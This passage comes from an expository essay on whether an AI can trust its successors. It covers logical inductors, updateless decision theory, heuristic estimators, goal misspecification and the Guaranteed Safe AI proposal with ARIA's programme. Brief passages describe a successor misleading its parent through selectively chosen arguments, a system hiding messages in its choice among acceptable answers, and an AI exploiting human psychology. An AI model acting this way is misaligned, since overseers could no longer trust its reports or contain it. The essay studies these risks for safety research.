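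Let φₙ be the claim that the nth number the supplier releases is prime. This claim is quick to write down, even if the nth number takes years to compute. If T can prove every φₙ separately, the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if T can't prove the general claim that every released number is prime. Otherwise a trader could buy φₙ whenever it cost less than 95 cents, wait for the proof, and start again. It would gain at least five cents each time and never risk more than a dollar.

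The probabilities also come to reflect whether theories are consistent. If T is consistent, the probability on day n that T has no contradiction of f(n) symbols or fewer approaches 1, for any computable function f. The same holds for any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including theories stronger than T, for which Pudlák conjectures that short certificates often don't exist. Garrabrant and colleagues call these results unimpressive by themselves, because a program could get them by assuming that every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction. But a logical inductor also learns to reject inconsistent theories. Given an efficiently generated list of inconsistent theories, the probability on day n that the nth theory is consistent approaches 0, even if the shortest contradictions are extremely long. For Con(T), which says that T has no contradiction of any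 length, the probability converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

### The self-trust theorem

Let f(n) be some day later than n. Very roughly, the self-trust theorem states that for large n,

P_n(φ | P_f(n)(φ) > p) ≳ p.

The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to 0 as n grows. The theorem applies to an efficiently generated sequence of claims, one per day, rather than to a single claim.

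The actual theorem replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a gradual one. Let S be 0 if the later probability is p or less and 1 if it is clearly above p, and let it rise steadily in between. The theorem then compares two expected values:

E_n(φ × S) ≳ p × E_n(S),

where φ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Suppose p is 95% and the inductor currently expects S to be 0.2, because it thinks there is about a 20% chance that it will become confident of φ. It must then give a probability of at least about 19% to becoming confident and being right.

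The gradual condition handles the self-referential sentence "on day n, I will assign this sentence a probability below 80%". The sentence's day-n price approaches 80%, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. The market can find such a price because the rules require every strategy to depend continuously on prices. Without this rule, a trader could buy the share at any price below 80 cents and sell it at 80 cents or above, and no price would stop it from trading. Under the gradual condition, the inductor can still treat such a sentence as false if it learns that the later probability is at least 80%.

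The later self in this theorem is the same inductor after more days of calculation. A parent considering a successor of a different design would have to learn how reliable that successor is, as it would learn any other pattern.

### What the prices cost to compute

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. On day n it does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient traders, gives them limited budgets and combines them into one, with less weight on those further down the list.
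2. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

Because the strategies are continuous, such prices always exist. The combined trader's gains over all days add up to less than a dollar, so it doesn't exploit the market. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined one could too, so no single trader can.

The search tries one price list after another and checks each against every combination of truth values. With ten sentences and prices in whole cents, there are 101¹⁰ price lists and 2¹⁰ combinations, or about 10²³ checks. At a billion checks a second, all of them would take more than three million years. The search may succeed much earlier, and a better algorithm would not try prices blindly, but the market has to cover more and more sentences over time.

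Garrabrant and colleagues chose definitions that make the proofs clear rather than the algorithm fast. They call its running time "abysmal". They also call it "underspecified", because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. They describe a trade-off between the time spent computing each day's prices and the number of days the prices take to become accurate. For example, admitting only traders that run in time proportional to n² would make the prices quicker to compute, but the prices would not reflect patterns that only slower traders can find. They list working out the exact trade-off as an open problem.

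### No guarantee by a given date

A parent with a deadline would like to know on which day the probabilities become reliable. No program can calculate this in general. Suppose one could calculate, for any φ and any margin ε, a day after which φ's price would stay above 1 − ε if T proves φ. A program could then decide whether T proves φ by running two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of φ.
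2. Look for a margin and a day after the calculated one on which the price is still too low.

If T proves φ, the first search finds the proof. If it doesn't, the probability of φ settles at a value below 1, so the other search succeeds. Together the two searches would decide what T proves, which is undecidable, so no such calculation exists.

The criterion also places no limit on early mistakes. If the prices for the first million days were replaced with arbitrary values, the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a finite number of days. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) says that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". That trust gives little assurance for a handover on a particular day, whereas a statistical test with an error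 budget limits the risk at every step.

Trusting later beliefs is not enough to trust later actions. Suppose an agent uses a logical inductor to compare acting by itself from day t to day f(t) with letting another algorithm act during that time. The other algorithm's actions may take too long to compute, so that no efficient trader can find the sentence that describes them and bet on it. Also, if the agent's utility function is continuous, actions in the distant future matter less and less. When t is late enough, actions between t and f(t) make almost no difference to total utility, so the agent will rate the two options as nearly equal whatever the algorithms do. This makes a tiling theorem easy to prove but useless. A useful theorem has to rescale the utility function so that actions during those days still matter.

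### Agents that test promises

In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed bounded rational inductive agents, which learn from the results of their decisions. In each round the agent makes a choice and estimates its reward. It also considers hypotheses, each of which recommends a choice and predicts a reward. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and may ignore it only if the actual rewards keep falling short of the predictions.

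Suppose the supplier expects to release 10 primes an hour, and a hypothesis predicts that a new method will release 12. If tests of the method yield 9 an hour, the hypothesis's total shortfall grows by 3 with every test, and the supplier can keep using its old method. If they yield 12, the supplier has to raise its estimate to about 12, and that estimate will stay accurate only if it chooses methods that do as well.

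Such an agent has less to compute than a logical inductor because it needs estimates only for the decisions it faces. A logical inductor has to find prices that satisfy all traders at once, for a growing list of sentences. The agent does have to carry out its tests, though, and some of them will go badly. The supplier can tolerate an hour with a poor method, but a parent can't take back a permanent handover after testing it. The guarantee also covers only the long run, so it doesn't give a date by which the agent will be reliable.

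### Updateless agents and self-modification

In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in. The agent evaluates actions with its original probabilities, without updating them on what it has since observed.

Updatelessness removes a common reason for self-modification. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45. An ordinary agent refuses once it sees heads, because paying would only lose it $10. Before the toss, it would therefore prefer to rewrite itself to pay. An updateless agent already pays on heads, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself for this reason.

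Demski and colleagues prove tiling theorems for two versions of UDT, which they present as mathematical sketches. In each case, the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. The theorems also apply to an agent whose probabilities are badly wrong, so they show that its way of making decisions is stable, not that its conclusions are true.

UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy, which specifies an action for every possible situation. Its theorem needs one assumption, called Policy Fairness, that the value of a policy depends only on how the agent ends up behaving, not on whether it gets there by rewriting itself. For every policy with self-modification, there is one without it that leads to the same behaviour, so the two are equally good. The proof is short because a single calculation settles everything in advance, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust.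 However, a powerful agent could not realistically plan this way.

An agent using UDT 1.0 chooses each action when the situation arises, but it can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability q, its expected payoff is $5q for red and $10(1 − q) for green. If q is above two thirds, it therefore presses red, even though pressing green twice would pay double, and it would benefit from rewriting itself.

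One theorem for UDT 1.0 rules this out with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, considered separately, must also seem at least as good as the agent's own action. Demski and colleagues object that the agent's trust in itself comes from this "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good" rather than from how it decides.

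Their more detailed theorem replaces Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination with five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification:** a self-modification changes what the agent does in exactly one other situation, and can't force it to modify itself again.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** forcing an action in that situation is worth the same as only pretending to force it and then taking it anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** the agent expects at least as much from "whichever action is best in combination" as it would if it knew which action that was.
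- **Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that the action it would choose separately is also the best in combination.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions will result.

Suppose the supplier could rewrite itself today so that it has to use test A tomorrow. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth the same as leaving its code alone and using A anyway, which is worth no more than the best combination of an action today and a test tomorrow. By Faith in Joint Argmax, if the supplier knows only that tomorrow's test will be the one from the best combination, it expects at least as much as that combination is worth. By Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure, it will choose that test, so forcing the choice has no advantage.

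The proof assumes Faith in Joint Argmax, which requires the agent to know too much. Suppose the best combination is worth 95, but the supplier hasn't done the calculation and expects only 90 from whatever it will choose tomorrow. Forcing a particular test could then seem up to 5 better. To rule this out, the supplier must know how good its choice will be, or overestimate it, before knowing what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and regard it as close to a violation of the Vingean principle. The proof also uses expectations about other expectations, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Demski and colleagues cite a framework for doing this consistently, but it is not computationally feasible.

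### Attempts to do without omniscience

UDT is difficult to combine with logical induction, although the combination seems a natural solution. UDT relies on an agent's original probabilities, but a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. UDT also requires probabilities for what the agent might learn. A logical inductor would learn tomorrow's complete list of prices, and a sentence stating that whole list is longer than any sentence it prices today.

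In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat assigned prices to these very long sentences so that each day's changes count as an ordinary update on the new price list. This gives UDT something to treat as an observation. Demski and colleagues still find his conditions incomplete, because they allow an inductor to be certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's. The 2025 paper only conjectures which further conditions would be enough. Demski and Martín Soto had defined a version of UDT for this setting in 2023, but it did not lead to a tiling theorem, and Demski himself says it was not very good.

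An unreviewed online manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to go further. It lets the agent underestimate the value of its later choice by some amount ε and shows that self-modification can then seem better by at most ε. This error does not grow in the rest of the proof. The manuscript argues that the errors average out to zero over time if the agent also learns as a bounded rational inductive agent does.

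An average of zero still allows large errors. An agent that made a large error in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on up to a million would have erred in seven rounds, or 0.0007% of the total, but the handover might take place in one of those seven.

The argument also requires the agent's choices in different situations to be independent. Suppose action a is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does elsewhere, and action b is worth 0.8 or 0.1. Action a is better either way. But if choosing a suggests that the agent will do the less favourable thing elsewhere, and choosing b suggests the opposite, then a seems to be worth 0.2 and b 0.8. The manuscript proposes two ways around this. One is to restrict the theorem to situations in which the agent's actual choice is best whatever it does elsewhere. The other is to require the agent to explore its options, but this brings back the problem of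 handovers that can't be undone. The proof also assumes coherence conditions that Demski and colleagues only proposed, so even if the proof is correct, someone would still have to build an agent that meets them.

### Estimates from arguments

A successor could also give its parent reasons that fall short of proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose a heuristic estimator in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). This is an efficient program that takes a claim and a set of arguments and gives a best guess at the claim's probability. It always gives an estimate, which it revises as it receives more arguments, whereas a proof checker establishes nothing about a claim until it is given a valid proof.

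Arguments of this kind treat two quantities as independent until someone points out a connection, which can save an enormous amount of computing time. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that turns data into 256 bits. Finding out for certain whether any 256-bit input produces all zeros might require trying all 2²⁵⁶ inputs, or about 10⁷⁷. If the outputs behave like independent random strings, each has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of being all zeros, so the chance that at least one input produces all zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

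Such estimates can be completely wrong. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so treating x and x + 2 as independent suggests that both are prime infinitely often, which most mathematicians believe. The same reasoning suggests that x and x + 1 are both prime infinitely often, although one of them is always even. The estimator would assign this false claim a probability of 1 until someone supplied that fact.

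Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- It estimates a constant as that constant.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It accepts what proofs establish.
- It ignores irrelevant arguments.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- It treats quantities as independent if no argument connects them.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator that had all six. None of the six requires an estimator to trust the estimates it will make after reading more arguments.

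They deliberately leave out a property that would justify such trust in every case, namely that an additional argument never makes an estimate worse. They don't expect any estimator to have it. Suppose a component's true failure rate is 5% and the estimate is also 5%. One valid argument about a weakness raises the estimate to 8%, and another about a safeguard brings it back to 5%. A parent that reads only one of them ends up with a less accurate estimate. A successor that chooses which arguments to show could therefore mislead its parent without making a false statement.

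## Sound reasoning and the right goals

A successor can mislead its parent by choosing which arguments to show, without ever stating or believing anything false. In that case its reasoning is sound but its goal is wrong. A successor can also have the right goal but reason unsoundly. Two versions of the prime supplier illustrate the difference.

### Two faulty suppliers

Supplier A reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA) without error. It has the tiling agents' goal G, that no composite number is ever released. It proves that 97 is prime and sends 97 to every customer. Everything it has proved is true and it has fully achieved its goal, but any customer can break every other customer's encryption.

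Supplier B has the goal the owners intended, which is to give each customer a prime that nobody else has and nobody can guess. But it has a faulty inference rule that lets it infer φ from "φ implies ψ" and ψ. B knows Fermat's theorem that if n is prime, then n divides 2ⁿ − 2. It calculates that 341 divides 2³⁴¹ − 2, concludes that 341 is prime, and releases it, although 341 = 11 × 31.

B would fail any certification of sound reasoning. A proof checker rejects the step about 341, and a general proof of soundness fails at the faulty rule. B can't even be certified as consistent, because its rule lets it infer 0 = S0 from two true statements, "0 = S0 implies 0 = 0" and "0 = 0".

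None of these certificates detects A's fault, which appears only when somebody compares G with what the owners want. If the owners write down another condition, such as "no two customers get the same number", a program can quickly find that the sequence 97, 97 satisfies G but violates the condition. Checks like this reveal omissions one at a time and can't show that none remain. Showing that would require a complete statement of what the owners want, which they could have given to A as its goal instead of G.

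### The goal as a symbol

In the tiling agents' five-line proof, G is a single symbol, and no step depends on its meaning. If "every number released is composite" replaced G throughout, every line would still be valid. Schmidhuber's machine takes its utility function from its axioms. In the Botworld project, the designers decide what "safe" means. One of Kumar and Fallenstein's examples is that a certain robot is never destroyed.

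A certificate therefore passes on the goal with any errors it contains, even over a million handovers. For example, A approves a successor because it will release no composite numbers, but that successor may also send the prime number 97 to everybody.

This can also prevent later corrections. A could approve a successor with the owners' fuller goal, because a supplier that releases only new, unguessable primes releases no composites. But if the owners realised that they also needed a few composite numbers to test their equipment, A could never approve a successor that supplied them, because it would violate G.

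### Which problem to solve first

One argument for working on reasoning first is that the problem can be stated exactly. "Everything it proves is true" has a mathematical definition for sentences of arithmetic, while "harmful" has no agreed definition. The other argument is that a method for preserving a goal through many rewrites will be useful whatever goal people eventually choose. Kumar and Fallenstein wrote in their 2017 slides, "Proofs are premature: specifications for AI still unclear". They made an exception for reasoning about more powerful successors, the one area where they thought formal methods could already help.

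The argument against is that a better reasoner serves a wrong goal more effectively. A weak supplier with A's goal might never notice that it can send everyone the same number, so it would keep looking for new primes and the omission in G would do no harm. The omission becomes dangerous once the supplier is good enough to find the shortcut. A similar effect appears in Moser and colleagues' chain of programs, where the measured score rises and the true score falls over repeated replacements.

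Strictly, this argument is about capability, since a sound reasoner can also be a weak one. But soundness and capability are connected in practice, because a program that can't certify successors may have to stay as it is. Solving the Löbian obstacle would therefore remove a limit on self-improvement. It seems reasonable to study reasoning first, but people have to choose the right goal before they hand over control, because the certificate preserves the goal that the program has at that point.

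Kumar and Fallenstein ended their slides by calling for specifications. They also suggested designing systems so that safety follows from one component computing the right function, because a proof can then cover that component. Their example was seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof of correctness.

### Has the program read its rules correctly?

People often state goals in ordinary language, and a program then has to work out what the words mean. Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, asks how hard it is for a program to check its own reading. The formal problem has three parts:

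- a list of ambiguous terms, each with exactly two possible meanings
- a list of constraints on which meanings can go together
- a statement S, which claims that some choice of meanings for its own terms satisfies all the constraints

Semantic self-verification is the problem of deciding whether S is true. Young's example is an AI system with the principles "be helpful", "be honest" and "protect privacy". "Helpful" can mean doing what users request or serving their best interests. "Honest" can mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. There are two constraints:

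1. If "helpful" means doing what users request, "privacy" can't mean not recording, because good answers need the conversation history.
2. If "honest" means correcting misconceptions, "helpful" must mean serving best interests, because a correction may go against a request.

Of the eight possible readings, five satisfy both constraints, so S is true.

To show that the problem is hard in general, Young translates 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula true, where the formula joins clauses by "and" and each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or". Take this formula with two clauses:

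(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃)

The translation works as follows:

1. Each variable xᵢ becomes a term tᵢ, with meaning 1 for "true" and meaning 0 for "false".
2. The first clause becomes the constraint "t₁ has meaning 1, or t₂ has meaning 0, or t₃ has meaning 1". The second becomes "t₁ has meaning 0, or t₂ has meaning 1, or t₃ has meaning 0".
3. S claims that some reading satisfies both constraints.

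Giving all three terms meaning 1 satisfies both constraints, just as making all three variables true satisfies the formula. The first constraint rules out only the reading 0, 1, 0, and the second rules out only 1, 0, 1, so six of the eight readings satisfy both. For any formula, S is true exactly when the formula has a solution.

The translation takes time proportional to the number of variables plus the number of clauses, so a fast method for semantic self-verification would also give a fast method for 3-SAT. A program can also check a proposed reading quickly by going through the constraints. The problem is therefore NP-complete, like the verification of ReLU networks. The difficulty comes entirely from the constraints, not from the self-reference in S.

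### What a worst-case result shows

The theorem shows that unless P equals NP, no method can quickly check every possible set of rules, though a particular set may still be easy to check. Forty ambiguous terms give 2⁴⁰ readings, which a program testing a billion a second could go through in about 18 minutes. When each constraint links only two terms, as in Young's own example, a known method always solves them in polynomial time. Young recommends writing rules with little overlap, in a form where each settled meaning leads directly to the next.

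Young also proposes a test based on response time: a system that answers quickly when its rules are complex can't have verified its reading completely. This goes further than the theorem allows, because the rules may be an easy case, and a developer could check a fixed set of rules once, before the system answers anything. Young replies that safety depends on the worst case because attackers look for it. That is a fair point if an attacker can introduce new terms and constraints, but an attacker who can't change the rules can't make them harder to check.

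The more serious limitation is that the problem is only to decide whether some consistent reading exists. The five acceptable readings of "helpful", "honest" and "privacy" differ on all three words, and a program could pass by adopting any of them. Young therefore defines a second problem, whether all consistent readings agree on the terms that matter for safety, and conjectures that it is harder. Young suggests that the system should stop or ask a person if the readings disagree. Even if only one consistent reading exists, it might not be the one the authors intended.

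### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to supply the goal and the proof together. A guaranteed safe system in their sense has three components. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A verifier shows, by a proof or a bound on probability, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They rank the ways of building each component:

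| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None; assumptions remain implicit in the training data | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by experts | None needed; the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
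| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The rule "releases no composite numbers" describes only the supplier's output, so it needs no model of the customers. With a world model, the owners could instead specify an outcome, such as a chance below one in a million that an eavesdropper reads any message this year. If the model included eavesdroppers who buy numbers themselves, the verifier would reject supplier A. The owners would no longer have to think of the rule against repeats, but they would have to describe the eavesdroppers correctly.

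Dalrymple and colleagues show how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, and 99.9% if it is one in a million.

They also acknowledge Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. A stand-in for "harm" may match people's judgement in ordinary cases but fail when a capable system optimises for it. Partly for this reason, they require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further.

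### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing, but the verification covered only faults in the code. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect verification of the code would leave about 80% of the risk.

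Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. He says that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data would be missing too, since a map of one millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes.

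Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as a sound gate rejects some good successors. The reply deals well with the demand for a simulated body, but it covers only one route to harm. A test for viral entry would miss DNA inserted directly into human cells by gene editing, which Dickson had also mentioned.

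Martinez Suñe points out in a comment that the specification can allow a stated probability of harm, although Dickson takes the proposal to promise a failure rate of zero. Ammann adds that a guarantee can be useful even if it covers only a short time. For example, a system can run a capable controller alongside a simple backup, and verify only that for the next two steps the backup could still restore safety. Because the guarantee depends on a model that may be wrong, it also makes sense to have a monitor that switches to the backup if observations stop matching the model. A commenter on Ammann's post disagrees, calling useful approximations of this kind "risible" and saying that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Monitoring is less help when a parent AI hands over to its successor permanently, because the parent then has no backup to return to.

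Human behaviour is the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. Another commenter asks how anyone could list such a range for human psychology when the AI may be able to exploit it. Requiring proof of safety across a range wide enough to include people the system has manipulated might rule out almost every useful system. Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots and works best where the science is solid, as in electrical grids and supply chains.

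Dickson also objects that AI help with models and specifications may come too late, since he expects it to arrive after help with proofs. Finally, he asks how a buyer could know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann's answer is to combine cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware, which means trusting the hardware as well.

Ammann presents the approach as a way to contain the AI, not to correct its goals. A system with bad goals could still hide a message in its choice among acceptable answers, so Ammann would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. For example, a supplier asked for "some 300-digit prime" has an enormous number of primes to choose from. If it is asked for "the smallest prime above the customer's random number", it can choose only whether to answer.

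### What the programme has delivered

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest test of these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind one.

In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop the AI for this workflow. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He proposed a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration of the programme's tools.

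Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, moves £18 million from training models to tools for modelling and verification. It also treats early international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely, and starts with cybersecurity. By then, the work on tools was fully funded, but some money for applications had not been allocated. The programme will end in late 2027. Two years after the 2024 proposal, it had funded research and tools that were still being developed, but had dropped its plan for a general gatekeeper.

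Dickson largely accepted the hope that proofs will become easy to produce. Fast progress in AI supports that hope but does less to answer his doubts about specifications. Ammann expects that as machines do more of the proving, trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. The programme aims to help them with tools that look for surprising cases. Such a tool could show the supplier's owners that 97, 97, 97 satisfies their specification, but they would still have to recognise that this isn't what they wanted.
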